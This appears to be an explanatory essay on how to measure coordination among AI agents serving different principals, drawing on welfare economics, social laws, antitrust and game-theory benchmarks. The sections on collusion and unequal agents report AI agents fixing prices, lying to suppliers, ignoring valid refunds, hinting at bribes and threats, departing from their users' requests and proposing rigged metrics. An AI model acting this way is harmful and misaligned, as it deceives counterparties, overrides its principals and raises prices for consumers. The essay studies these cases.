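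The economist Gerard Debreu proposed measuring waste in resources instead of welfare. In his 1951 article, Debreu (1951), in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, set out to put a number on the "dead loss" when an economy falls short of Pareto efficiency. His coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that would be enough, if people used them well, to keep everyone as well off as they are now:

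coefficient = the smallest r such that r × (all resources) can give everyone at least their present level of satisfaction

A coefficient of 0.7 means that the economy could do without 30% of every resource without making anyone worse off. The evaluator has to know what resources exist, how people can use them, and which other bundles each person would find as good as the present one. The evaluator doesn't have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because the calculation holds each person at their own present level.

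Suppose that Ana and Ben share 10 units of computing time and 10 units of storage. Ana values only computing time and Ben values only storage, but each holds 5 units of both. They would be equally well off with just 5 units of computing time for Ana and 5 units of storage for Ben. That is half of the total of each resource, so the coefficient is 0.5. The same calculation gives the following scores for other allocations.

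| Allocation | Ana's computing time | Ben's storage | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| They swap 3 units | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Ana takes 4 units of each resource from Ben | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| They swap all 5 units | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ana holds everything | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the coefficient is the larger of Ana's computing time and Ben's storage, divided by 10. It rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when Ana and Ben make a swap that helps them both, but to 0.9 if Ana takes most of what Ben has. Sustaining her higher satisfaction then takes more computing time, so less of the total could be spared. The coefficient does not compare Ana with Ben within any one allocation, but an evaluator who ranks these allocations by it will prefer the theft to the swap.

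The last row has a different problem, because Ana holds everything and the coefficient is 1 even though she could give Ben all the storage without being worse off. The coefficient doesn't reflect this waste because it shrinks all resources in the same proportion, and Ana needs every unit of the computing time. The encyclopedia article *Pareto efficiency* has a similar example, in which one person holds two resources and has no use for the second. It calls such an allocation weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative makes everybody strictly better off. Ana's allocation isn't efficient under the stricter definition used for the workshop, because giving Ben the storage could help him without hurting her.

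This flaw disappears if everyone wants more of every resource and the resources are finely divisible. Ben could then share some of his gain with Ana, making both strictly better off, and both their bundles could then shrink slightly without leaving either worse off than before. But the problem with the theft would remain.

The evaluator also has to decide which resources to shrink. Suppose computing time is fixed and only storage can be reduced. After the swap of 3 units, Ben needs 8 of the 10 units of storage, so the score is again 0.8. After the theft he needs only 1, so the score falls to 0.1, and the swap ranks above the theft. Caradonna and Raines mention Debreu's coefficient alongside methods that measure utility in amounts of goods. With those methods too, choosing a different bundle of goods as the yardstick can reverse the ranking.

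Another practical obstacle is the need for information about individuals. *Debreu's Coefficient of Resource Utilization, the Solow Residual and TPF* removes this need and shows that doing so is equivalent to assuming Leontief preferences, under which people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If an evaluator assumed that Ana and Ben each wanted equal amounts of computing time and storage, the equal split would score 1, because neither could spare anything, and the evaluator would miss that half of everything is idle. A platform that records only how much computing time and storage its users hold could make the same mistake.

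### Guarantees that hold whatever the others do

Computer scientists have studied coordination in another way, by asking whether each agent can be sure of carrying out its own plan. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, imagined a building with a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. Having one programmer plan every robot's movements would be impractical, and robots that had to negotiate each time their paths crossed might never stop negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed laws that all the programmers would know in advance, such as a rule that robots keep to the right.

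A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. It counts as useful if every agent can get from any important situation to any other by a legal plan that works whatever legal actions the other agents take. To test a law, the evaluator needs to know what the agents can do, what follows from their actions, and which situations are important, but doesn't need to know the principals' utilities.

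A useful law can still be inefficient. In one example, robots that cannot detect one another move around a square grid. The law requires them to follow a single loop through every point, in the same direction and without stopping. They never collide, and each eventually reaches every destination. But on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot that wants to reach the point just behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

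Shoham and Tennenholtz then suppose that the robots can detect others one step away. They design a law with one-way roads, priority rules at junctions, and a fixed procedure for entering and leaving the blocks between the roads. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey equal in length to the grid's width takes a robot about three times as long as it would alone. Both laws pass the test of usefulness, so the test doesn't measure how much better the second one is.

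Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare useful laws by how much each one forbids. They call a useful law minimal if no other useful law allows every agent all the same options and gives at least one agent more. Suppose Ana and Ben each need the workshop's only saw once a day, at whatever time suits them. They might adopt any of three rules.

| Rule | Ana may use the saw in the | Ben may use the saw in the |
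|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning or afternoon | Evening |
| 2 | Morning | Afternoon or evening |
| 3 | Morning | Evening |

All three rules guarantee each person a turn without a clash. Rule 3 isn't minimal, because it needlessly leaves the saw idle in the afternoon, and rules 1 and 2 both relax it. Rules 1 and 2 are minimal, since giving either person another slot would make a clash possible. Choosing between them means deciding who gets the afternoon. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz acknowledge that there may be several minimal laws and that choosing one may require an outside criterion. One criterion they consider is simplicity, which favours laws that agents with limited abilities can follow, but it would not help here because rules 1 and 2 are equally simple.

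These guarantees depend on every agent following the law, which Shoham and Tennenholtz assume. They leave open what happens if some agents do not. Tennenholtz (1998) notes that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for some of them to obey. This is the normal situation for agents with different principals. If Ben's assistant can take the saw in the morning and leave Ana's assistant to deal with the clash, rule 1 guarantees Ana nothing unless someone enforces it.

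### Plans that wait for one another

A guarantee is harder to give when one agent's work depends on another's. *Coordinating Self-Interested Planning Agents* (Buzing, ter Mors and colleagues, 2006) considers agents that share a large job but insist on planning independently and won't revise their plans afterwards. The paper illustrates its approach with freight that travels by several modes of transport.

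A companion paper, *Framework and Complexity Results for Coordinating Non-cooperative Planning Agents* (Steenhuisen, Witteveen and colleagues, 2006), defines a set of tasks as coordinated if, whatever plans the agents make within the constraints on their own tasks, some joint plan respects all of those plans. If the tasks are not coordinated, the designer can add constraints before the agents start planning. The smallest number of added constraints needed measures how far the original arrangement was from being coordinated.

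In their example, four agents have two tasks each. We can picture them as four carriers along a road. One container travels east, passing from carrier 1 to 2, 3 and 4, while another travels west in the opposite order. Each carrier decides which container to handle first. Suppose carrier 1 insists on taking the westbound container first and carrier 3 insists on the eastbound one. Carrier 3 won't move the westbound container until the eastbound one arrives, but carrier 1 is holding the eastbound one until the westbound one arrives. Neither container can complete its journey, even though each carrier's plan makes sense on its own.

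Steenhuisen and colleagues solve this with three constraints, which require carriers 2, 3 and 4 to handle the westbound container first. Carrier 1 can then choose either order. If it waits for the westbound container, that container will reach it. If it sends the eastbound container first, the others can still deliver the westbound one before they handle the eastbound one.

Two constraints would not be enough, because any two carriers that are both free to choose can block each other. But the designer could leave any of the four carriers free. To leave carrier 4 free, for example, the designer must require the other three to handle the eastbound container first. All four solutions add three constraints, so they score the same on this measure, even though the companies may care a great deal about which of them keeps its freedom.

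Yadati Narasimha (2013), in *Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling*, treats the smallest set of constraints as the one that leaves the agents the most autonomy. In his example, eight transport companies carry crude oil from a drilling rig to refineries and bring diesel back. A central plan would fix the order of tasks for all eight. Five constraints are enough to prevent deadlock, and they leave three companies free to choose their own order. But counting constraints gives the same weight to one that forces a company to send a plane back empty as to one that another company would have followed anyway.

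The calculation is also difficult. Steenhuisen and colleagues report that checking whether a set of tasks is coordinated is easy if no agent has more than three tasks, but computationally intractable in general if agents may have four. Finding the smallest set of added constraints is intractable in general even with two tasks per agent. In *Solving the Plan Coordination Problem*, Scharpff (2010) combined several techniques into an exact method that solved almost all moderately sized problems within an hour. For larger problems, a designer may have to accept a working set of constraints that is larger than necessary.

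Even a full guarantee that agents' plans will be compatible doesn't mean that the agents have found every mutually beneficial deal. *Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning with an Application in Logistics* distinguishes coordination before planning, which ensures that independent plans will fit together, from coordination after planning, in which agents cut their costs by exchanging resources. Two carriers might each send a half-empty truck along the same route on the same day. Their plans are compatible, but both would save money by sharing a truck.

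### Why a single score takes sides

Each of these measures has problems when it must rank outcomes that the principals disagree about. The workshop table shows why the difficulty goes beyond the design of any one measure. This argument is an inference from the table and Arrow's theorem, and Debreu, Kirzner and the researchers on social laws do not make it themselves.

An evaluator whose measure of coordination puts Y above W has sided with Ana, because Ben prefers W to Y. That ranking seems natural because Y is Pareto-efficient and W is not.

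Giving two outcomes the same score whenever Ana and Ben disagree about them, in order to stay neutral, would hide a preference they share. They disagree about X and Y, and about Y and W, so all three outcomes would get the same score, even though both principals prefer X to W. Any score that puts X above W must therefore favour Ana or Ben in at least one of their disagreements. A single number can't express that neither outcome is better without also implying that they are equally good.

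Arrow's theorem generalises the problem by showing that any measure that builds a complete ranking from people's rankings alone must fail at least one of the theorem's conditions.

| Measure | Information needed | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of missed dealings | A list of outcomes and everyone's rankings | Independence from other options |
| Share of goals met | One goal per principal | The refusal to compare, since every goal counts equally |
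| Debreu's coefficient | Resources, their uses and each person's preferences | Independence from other options |
| Guarantees, with laws compared by what they forbid | Possible actions, their effects and the goals to protect | A complete ranking |

The count of missed dealings is no longer independent when someone splits one timetable into seven. The ranking of two allocations by Debreu's coefficient can reverse even when people hold and want the same things as before. Suppose one allocation gives Ana 6 units of computing time and Ben 9 of storage, while another gives Ana 8 and Ben 2. With 10 units of each resource in total, the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.8. If the platform adds 10 units of storage that nobody uses, the first score falls to 0.6, because Ben's 9 units are now less than half of the storage, while the second stays at 0.8.

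These measures can reasonably be defended as descriptions that don't imply which outcome is better. A coefficient of 0.9, for example, may only measure how few resources could be spared. But developers usually want a score so that they can choose between agents. If one assistant tends to reach Y and another tends to reach W, a developer who releases the one with the higher score has made a choice at Ana's or Ben's expense, even if the score was meant only as a description.

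Trade-offs also return when designers consider the resources needed to implement a guarantee. In the lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ågotnes (2012) considers laws that take a lot of resources to implement and designers who have several objectives with different priorities, which makes choosing a law an optimisation problem. If one objective is to protect Ana's access to the saw and another is to protect Ben's, the designer's priorities act like the weights in a weighted sum.

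An evaluator can avoid all this by ranking one outcome above another only when the first is a Pareto improvement on the second. Degrees of coordination still make sense along a series of such improvements, such as from no deal to W and then to X. But this approach ranks only four of the ten pairs among the workshop's five outcomes, and it ranks an even smaller share for larger groups. If ten principals ranked two outcomes independently and at random, the chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 512.

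## Whose purposes count, and from what starting point

The workshop table has a column for Ana, a column for Ben and a row for what happens if they don't agree. Before applying any criterion, an evaluator has to choose who gets a column, what counts as the default if they don't agree, and what the numbers mean, and each of these choices can reverse the verdict.

### People outside the deal

Suppose four buyers value a good at $10, $9, $5 and $4. Two firms make it for $2 apiece and leave the pricing to AI agents. If competition brings the price down to cost, all four buyers get one. If the agents collude, their most profitable single price is $9, which only the first two buyers will pay. Alternatively, the agents might learn the most each buyer will pay and charge exactly that.

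| Price | Buyers served | Buyers' gain | Firms' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 for everyone | 4 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| $9 for everyone | 2 | $1 | $14 | $15 |
| Each buyer's limit | 4 | $0 | $20 | $20 |

If a dollar matters equally to everyone, collusion at $9 lowers summed welfare by $5, which is what the last two buyers would have gained by buying at cost. On the coordination view, collusion blocks two trades with buyers who would pay more than the good costs to make. Like the two colluding sellers in the earlier example, the firms refuse these trades knowingly. But they could hurt no one by continuing to charge the first two buyers $9 and offering the good to the other two for $3. The firms would earn $2 more, and the last two buyers would gain $2 and $1.

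Both findings depend on counting the buyers. If the buyers shop for themselves, the firms are the only principals in this market. A developer who counts only principals would find that collusion raises the firms' total gain from $0 to $14 and that their plans fit together well.

The remedy for the blocked trades also leads towards the last row of the table. According to The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, US retailers already use AI for "surveillance pricing", to find out which customers will stay or leave at a given price. If the firms' agents knew every buyer's limit, they would serve all four buyers and keep the whole $20 for the firms. The total would be as high as under competition and every beneficial trade would happen, so the buyers would have no grounds for complaint under either summed welfare or plan coordination.

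The Nash product and the minimum don't settle the matter either. If we count the two firms as one party, each row has at least one party that gains nothing, so all three rows score zero under both rules. A single price of $3 would score higher under both rules, because the buyers would gain $7, $6, $2 and $1 and the firms would together gain $4.

### Evidence of collusion between agents

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeatedly set prices against each other. The agents saw their own sales and profits but not the formula for demand. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit settled on prices about 22% above the competitive price.

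An agent has a reason to keep its price high if undercutting today would start a price war that costs it more later. An agent that cares only about immediate profit has no such reason, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices doesn't know when to retaliate. Consistent with this, prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one of the two agents was short-sighted, and 7% above it when one had less data than the other. With three patient agents, prices were 36% above the competitive level, but with five they were only 3% above it. Differences between agents don't always protect buyers, though. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger's lead, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

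Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies in a similar market. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive benchmark. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that benchmark, and adding an active new competitor had the strongest effect.

Both studies used simple markets and older models, but newer models collude too. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has AI models run simulated businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 also joined cartels, but less than earlier models had.

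Cartels between agents can also collapse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, the minimum was $2.15 and GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements over the year. An evaluator who asked only how well the three sellers' plans fitted together would count these broken deals as failures, although customers got cheaper drinks.

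Under US antitrust law, illegal price coordination requires an agreement. In the law firm Goodwin's podcast *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the antitrust lawyer Arman Oruc explains that a petrol station may copy a rival's price but may not ask the rival to stick to it. Agents that raise prices just by watching each other may therefore stay within the law, even if they cost buyers as much as a cartel would. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them.

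Shared software is a harder case for the courts. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* reports that judges have been more receptive to claims that competitors pooled confidential data than to claims about the use of public information. Collusion may also become harder to detect. When sellers collude, officials can at least audit their public prices, but PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* warns that agents bargaining privately over, say, the last seat on a flight could reach cartel-like outcomes without leaving a usable record.

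### Where gains start

Whether personal pricing harms the first buyer depends on what it is compared with. He pays $10 for something worth $10 to him, so he is no worse off than if he had bought nothing, but he is $8 worse off than in a competitive market. The mutual-gain test therefore permits the sale if the default is no purchase, but rejects a switch from competition to personal pricing. Anyone who objects to the sale itself has to argue that buyers are entitled to a competitive price. Antitrust law offers some support for this, since Oruc describes its purpose as making companies compete so that consumers benefit.

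Summed welfare doesn't require a starting point, so an evaluator can use it without deciding who was entitled to what. But entitlements matter only through their effect on the total, and taking $8 from a buyer and giving it to a firm leaves the total unchanged. Non-aggregative criteria and the Nash product depend on the starting point, but they don't determine which starting point is fair.

Threats expose both weaknesses. Suppose Ana's assistant will report a trivial wiring fault and get the workshop closed for a month unless Ben pays her $100. If Ben pays, the money only moves from him to Ana, so successful extortion doesn't lower the total, apart from whatever people spend on making threats and guarding against them. If the evaluator takes the closure as the starting point, the payment even counts as benefiting them both.

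An evaluator can identify a threat by asking whether Ben would have been better off if Ana's assistant had never approached him. He would have been, so the evaluator can refuse to treat the closure as the default. But the first buyer would have been no better off if the seller had never approached him, so this test doesn't rule out the seller taking everything the buyer is willing to give. Threats are also hard to separate from offers when a proposal contains both. Dagens reports that Opus 5 offered its rivals cheap stock if they followed its retail prices, and hinted at bribes and threats in its messages.

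Agents can also bias the rules for settling a dispute. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes experiments in which Anthropic gave several agents conflicting instructions for the same task. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of the conflicts with a truce, whereas two older models mostly relied on force. In some runs, three agents agreed to hold a winner-takes-all tournament and to give way if they lost, even if that meant departing from their users' requests. In several of these, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a metric that looked neutral to the others but favoured the agent proposing it. A high rate of truces can therefore include settlements that one agent has rigged.

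### Unequal bargaining power

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, expect AI agents to replace some market prices with individual negotiations. If so, outcomes will depend more on who has the better agent, which favors people with more data, skill and computing power. Stocker and Lehr also warn that both sides may waste money on improving their bargaining positions.

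Suppose the first buyer and a seller bargain over the $8 between his limit and the cost. With equally good agents, they get $4 each. Either can pay $1 for a better agent, which gets $6 of the $8 if the other side doesn't upgrade.

| Who upgrades | Buyer's net gain | Seller's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Only the buyer | $5 | $2 | $7 |
| Only the seller | $2 | $5 | $7 |
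| Both | $3 | $3 | $6 |

Each does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and end up with $3. Summed welfare has fallen by $2, and on the coordination view they have missed a chance to agree not to upgrade.

If only the seller can afford the better agent, one dollar is wasted. Both sides would have preferred to skip the upgrade and agree on $5.50 for the seller and $2.50 for the buyer. An evaluator using either criterion would recommend this change because it saves the dollar, but would have no grounds under either one to object to the uneven split.

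### Redistributing first and trading afterwards

Economists have a standard way to separate the fairness of a starting point from the efficiency of what follows. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines, states that under certain conditions a competitive market can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what people own. An evaluator could then choose the transfers by an aggregative criterion and judge the trading by how well it coordinates people's plans.

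In the four-buyer case, a government might allow personal pricing but take $10 from the firms and give each buyer $2.50, whatever anyone buys or sells. All four trades would still happen, as long as the extra money didn't change the buyers' limits. The total would remain $20, and the buyers would get half of it.

Perrier argues that advanced AI systems could undermine this separation. Suppose the buyers receive their $2.50, but before they shop, a seller's agent persuades them that they need a more expensive model. The government based the transfers on preferences the buyers no longer have. Some rights also have no equivalent in goods, so a payment can't make up for losing them, and institutions have to protect them directly. Officials must also be able to tell whether agents are following the rules or only appear to be.

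Perrier shows that the standard method of proving the theorem needs these conditions, but does not rule out other methods that could work without them. Still, if an agent can change what people want between the transfer and the sale, fair transfers are not enough to make the later trades fair.

### Instructions, considered preferences and well-being

Anthropic reports that one employee in its classified market told Claude to negotiate in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. An agent that does this follows its instructions. If the persona costs the employee a few dollars, whether the agent has served the employee well depends on how much the joke was worth to them.

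A principal's instructions are what the person has told the agent to do. Considered preferences are what the person would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Well-being is how well the person's life goes, which may differ from both.

Suppose a man tells his agent late at night to bet $500 at the best odds it can find. A bookmaker's agent makes an offer, and the two agents agree on the bet within seconds. Judged by his instructions, this is a success. If he would say in the morning that he never wants to bet at night, it is a failure judged by his considered preferences. If gambling is ruining him, the bet may be bad for his well-being even if he still wants it after careful thought.

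This ambiguity affects both families of criteria. An evaluator who relies on the man's instructions will count the bet as a gain in summed welfare and find his plans well coordinated with the bookmaker's. His considered preferences are a better guide to what he cares about, but the evaluator has to predict them. Judging his well-being leaves even more room for the evaluator's own idea of a good life.

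Relying on instructions alone isn't safe either, because they leave a lot out. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said whether the agent may use any platform, when it should ask for consent or whether it can hand work to other agents. Kolt turns to the law of agency, which has long dealt with the authority and loyalty of human agents, but doubts that its usual remedies will work as well for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

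In the vending test, according to Dagens, the models' task was to maximise profit and outperform the competition. Opus 5 set a record for the test, with an average final balance of $11,182, but it ignored valid refund requests and lied to suppliers about rival quotes. It followed its instructions, but many owners wouldn't want a business run that way.

Perrier's earlier paper of April 2026, also called *Post-AGI Economies*, puts a limit on the damage when an agent's objective differs from its principal's welfare. If the agent picks the option it rates highest, and both use the same scale, then:

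principal's loss ≤ 2 × the agent's largest error in valuing any option

Suppose evenings are worth 5.9 to Ana and mornings 4. Her assistant undervalues evenings by 1 and overvalues mornings by 1, so it rates them at 4.9 and 5. It picks mornings, and Ana loses 1.9, just under the limit of 2. Overvaluing both by 1 would have done no harm. Errors can accumulate when agents delegate to other agents. In a chain of five agents that each add an error of up to 1, the limit on Ana's loss rises to 10.

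### Harmful purposes

Suppose one agent sells stolen bank details and another buys them. Each serves its principal faithfully, the price suits both, and they have not missed a better deal. If the evaluator counts only the two principals, the sale does well on both families of criteria.

Adding the account holders as parties only partly solves the problem. They never consented, so the deal fails the mutual-gain test if the default leaves their money where it was. Under summed welfare, their losses count against the thieves' gains, and the deal is bad only if the losses are larger. Many people would say that the thieves' gains should count for nothing. An evaluator can leave such gains out of the sum, but deciding which ones to leave out requires a moral judgement that the criterion does not provide.

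Spite raises the same issue even when no one commits a crime. If Ana enjoys seeing Ben's deliveries fail, her pleasure adds to summed welfare. On the coordination view, a plan of hers that depends on his failure is incompatible with his plan to succeed, but that doesn't show which of them should change plans.

### Platforms and developers as hidden principals

Most people don't build their own agents, so somebody else's interests may influence what an agent does. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent serves without its user's knowledge. They expect this problem to grow if agents replace people as visitors to websites. Advertisers pay for human attention, and they may then spend some of that money on influencing the agents instead.

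Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants run on a platform that secretly earns the equivalent of 5 points if they choose W and nothing if they choose X.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Platform | Sum without platform | Sum with platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the evaluator leaves the platform out, X has the higher total and both parties prefer it. If the evaluator includes the platform, W has the higher total, and the coordination view no longer objects to W because moving to X would hurt the platform. By either criterion, a platform that steers its users can get a better verdict just by being counted as a party.

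Leaving the platform out completely would also be wrong, since someone has to pay for the service. An evaluator can count the fee that Ana and Ben knowingly agreed to pay but give no weight to the hidden commission. This is again a judgement about entitlements, because the platform is entitled to the price it openly asked for but not to a say in the timetable.

The hidden interest may be hard to find. Someone who looked only at the final timetable would see that it leaves both Ana and Ben better off than no deal. Stocker and Lehr therefore want independent ways to measure what agents negotiate and whom they favour. They add that the better an agent serves people, the more people trust it and the more vulnerable they are if it stops.

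### Whether AI systems themselves count

Economists often defend markets with the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under this theorem, every equilibrium in complete, competitive markets is Pareto-efficient. To see why, suppose that some other arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person can't afford their share of it at current prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now, because otherwise they could have spent the difference on something they liked better. So the arrangement would cost more in total than everything the economy can provide, which is impossible.

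This argument concerns only the people whose welfare counts. Perrier's April paper points out that the theorem presupposes a fixed list of such beings and treats everything else as an instrument. Perrier would have institutions assign each AI system one of four statuses before trading begins:

- **Tool:** technology fixes what it does, and it has no welfare that counts.
- **Delegate:** it chooses on a principal's behalf, and only the principal's welfare counts.
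- **Self-directed agent:** its welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions.
- **Welfare subject:** its welfare counts for another reason, such as consciousness.

Ana's and Ben's assistants are delegates in this scheme. Perrier does not claim that any current AI system is conscious or has welfare, and stresses that strategic skill alone doesn't entitle a system to consideration.

Changing a system's status can change which outcomes are efficient. Suppose the assistants reach X by a method that is bad for them, and a gentler method would have led to the same timetable and left Ana and Ben no worse off. If the assistants are delegates, the result is efficient. If their welfare counts, the gentler method is a Pareto improvement. Conversely, W isn't efficient when only Ana and Ben count, but if an assistant is better off under W than under X, moving to X is no longer a Pareto improvement.

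Perrier accepts that someone who thinks all AI systems are tools can keep the ordinary theorem. But the theorem can't support the view that they are tools, because it takes as given which beings have welfare.

Doubt about an AI system's status affects the two families differently. In the later paper, Perrier allows institutions to give each being a status weight between 0 and 1. In a weighted sum, a being with a weight of 0.01 counts for a hundredth as much as Ana. In a Pareto comparison, a being with any weight above zero can prevent a change from counting as an improvement, just as Ana can.

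Copying creates the opposite problem. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 copies of an assistant, each with a weight of 0.01, and each copy gains a point if W replaces X. Their gains count for 10 points in total, outweighing the 2 points that Ana and Ben lose. Whoever controls the copying could decide the timetable by making enough copies. Under a Pareto comparison, a single copy is enough to block a move from W to X, and the other 999 make no difference. AI systems might also merge or split during a deal, so an evaluator would need a rule for which resulting systems count as the original parties.

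It may not be clear what an AI system prefers. Perrier considers systems whose choices depend so much on context that no single ranking explains them. An assistant might prefer mornings when asked by one platform and evenings when asked by another. The evaluator would then need a rule, based on facts that others can check, for which ranking to use in which context. Otherwise, the system's operator could get whichever preference it wanted by choosing who asks.

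## What current tests of AI agents measure

A published test of AI agents usually ends in a single score. Its designers decide what raises the score, and they don't always publish enough for others to apply a different criterion to the same results.

### Dilemmas scored by the highest total

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. In one of them, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development while a rival makes the same choice. The model reads the story from one side and picks an action, then does the same from the other side without seeing its first answer. The two answers determine the outcome. Each story has a table of payoffs between -10 and 10, but the numbers don't appear in the story. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the stories and the tables.

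The main score is the share of scenarios in which the two answers produce the highest total payoff. It averaged 61%, ranging from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Someone who prefers the coordination view would ask how often both players would have preferred another of the four possible outcomes. Cobben and colleagues don't report this, but it can be estimated from their other figures, including how often the answers form an equilibrium. The last column of the table gives the share of scenarios in which there was no other outcome that both players would have preferred.

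| Game | Scenarios | The players' problem | Highest total | No missed mutual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | Each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection | 47% | Up to 68% |
| Chicken | 379 | Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is worst for both | 77% | 90% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | A joint project is best for both, but risky for anyone who tries it alone | 57% | 57% |
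| Coordination | 180 | Both need to make the same choice, and either choice will do | 80% | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | Both want to make the same choice, but they prefer different ones | 47% | 49% |
| No conflict | 28 | One action is best for both | 100% | 100% |

Over the whole benchmark, the success rate rises from 61% to about 71%. The difference comes almost entirely from one-sided outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defected in 32% of scenarios, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. In most of the remaining failures, one player defected and the other cooperated. Total welfare is then lower than it could be, but any change would hurt the defector, so the players have not missed a mutual gain.

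The betrayed player still has reason to complain. If mutual defection is the default, that player is worse off than under the default, and the outcome fails the mutual-gain test. But the benchmark doesn't specify a default. To calculate the Nash product, Cobben and colleagues measure gains from each player's lowest payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff from being betrayed.

In the stag hunt, the two criteria give the same success rate. According to the equilibrium figures, both players chose the safe action in about 19% of scenarios, much like assistants stuck at W when both principals prefer X.

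### Why three welfare functions agree

Cobben and colleagues compared the sum, the minimum and the Nash product. All three select the same best outcomes in 90% of the scenarios and differ only in Chicken, so the paper reports only the sum in its main text and puts the other two in an appendix.

This agreement comes more from the games than from the rules. In three of the games (no conflict, coordination and the stag hunt), at least one outcome is best for both players, so any rule that respects Pareto improvements will select such an outcome. In the battle of the sexes, the two good outcomes usually have mirrored payoffs, such as 8 and 5 or 5 and 8, and all three rules rank them equally.

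The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken leave more room for the measures to rank outcomes differently, because a one-sided outcome could have a higher total than mutual cooperation, as Z has a higher total than X in the workshop. In the payoffs that GPT-5.1 wrote, this never happens in the prisoner's dilemma, but it happens in 6% of the Chicken scenarios, and the totals tie in another 33%. Suppose two drivers get 4 each if both swerve, 7 and 1 if only one swerves, and -9 each if they crash. The total is 8 whether one or both swerve. Both swerving gives a higher minimum, 4 compared with 1, and a higher product of the drivers' gains over a crash, 169 compared with 160.

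Most of the disagreements are ties like this one. Sacrificing one player gives a strictly higher total in only about 23 of the 1,535 scenarios, and whether to make that sacrifice is the question that divides people over Z. Even so, the choice of rule affects how models compare in Chicken. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 54% by the sum and 40% by the minimum, while Claude 4.5 Opus scores 92% and 97%.

All six games are symmetric, meaning the players face the same choices and rank the results the same way. Cobben and colleagues chose such games to separate the strategic problem from differences in power or information. They also argue that symmetry puts the players on a common scale, which justifies weighting them equally. As a check, they redrew the payoffs 1,000 times for each scenario without changing how any player ranked the results, and the order of the models barely changed.

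But each redraw changed both players' payoffs in the same way, so it could not test whether a point for one player is worth as much as a point for the other. Tripling only one player's payoffs can make exploitation the outcome with the highest total, as in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier to illustrate the price of anarchy. Two ministers can rank their options the same way even if one country has far more at stake than the other.

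### A different partner, different wording

In the main results, each model plays against itself. To estimate what happens when different models meet, Cobben and colleagues recombined the answers they already had, which they could do because no model knew who was on the other side. The share of outcomes with the highest total fell by 6 points on average, from 63% to 57%. (The first figure is above 61% because this comparison leaves out unreadable answers.)

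Scores fell the most for the most cooperative models. Claude 4.5 Opus fell by 21 points overall and by 44 in the prisoner's dilemma. Since it nearly always cooperates in that game, most of its new failures must be cases in which the other model defected and the player Opus was advising got the worst possible result. Someone choosing an adviser would want to know this, but the total doesn't show which player lost, and a count of missed gains doesn't include these cases.

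In the battle of the sexes game, pairing different models raised the score by 6 points. When one model plays both sides, it often chooses each player's own favourite, so the choices don't match. A more accommodating partner fixes the mismatch, but always by giving up its own principal's favourite.

How the story presents the payoffs also matters. When Cobben and colleagues added the numbers to the stories, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share of outcomes that were equilibria rose by 7.7. When they gave the models only the numbers, both models defected in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. An evaluator who tells agents their exact utilities to make the results easier to score may therefore change how the agents behave.

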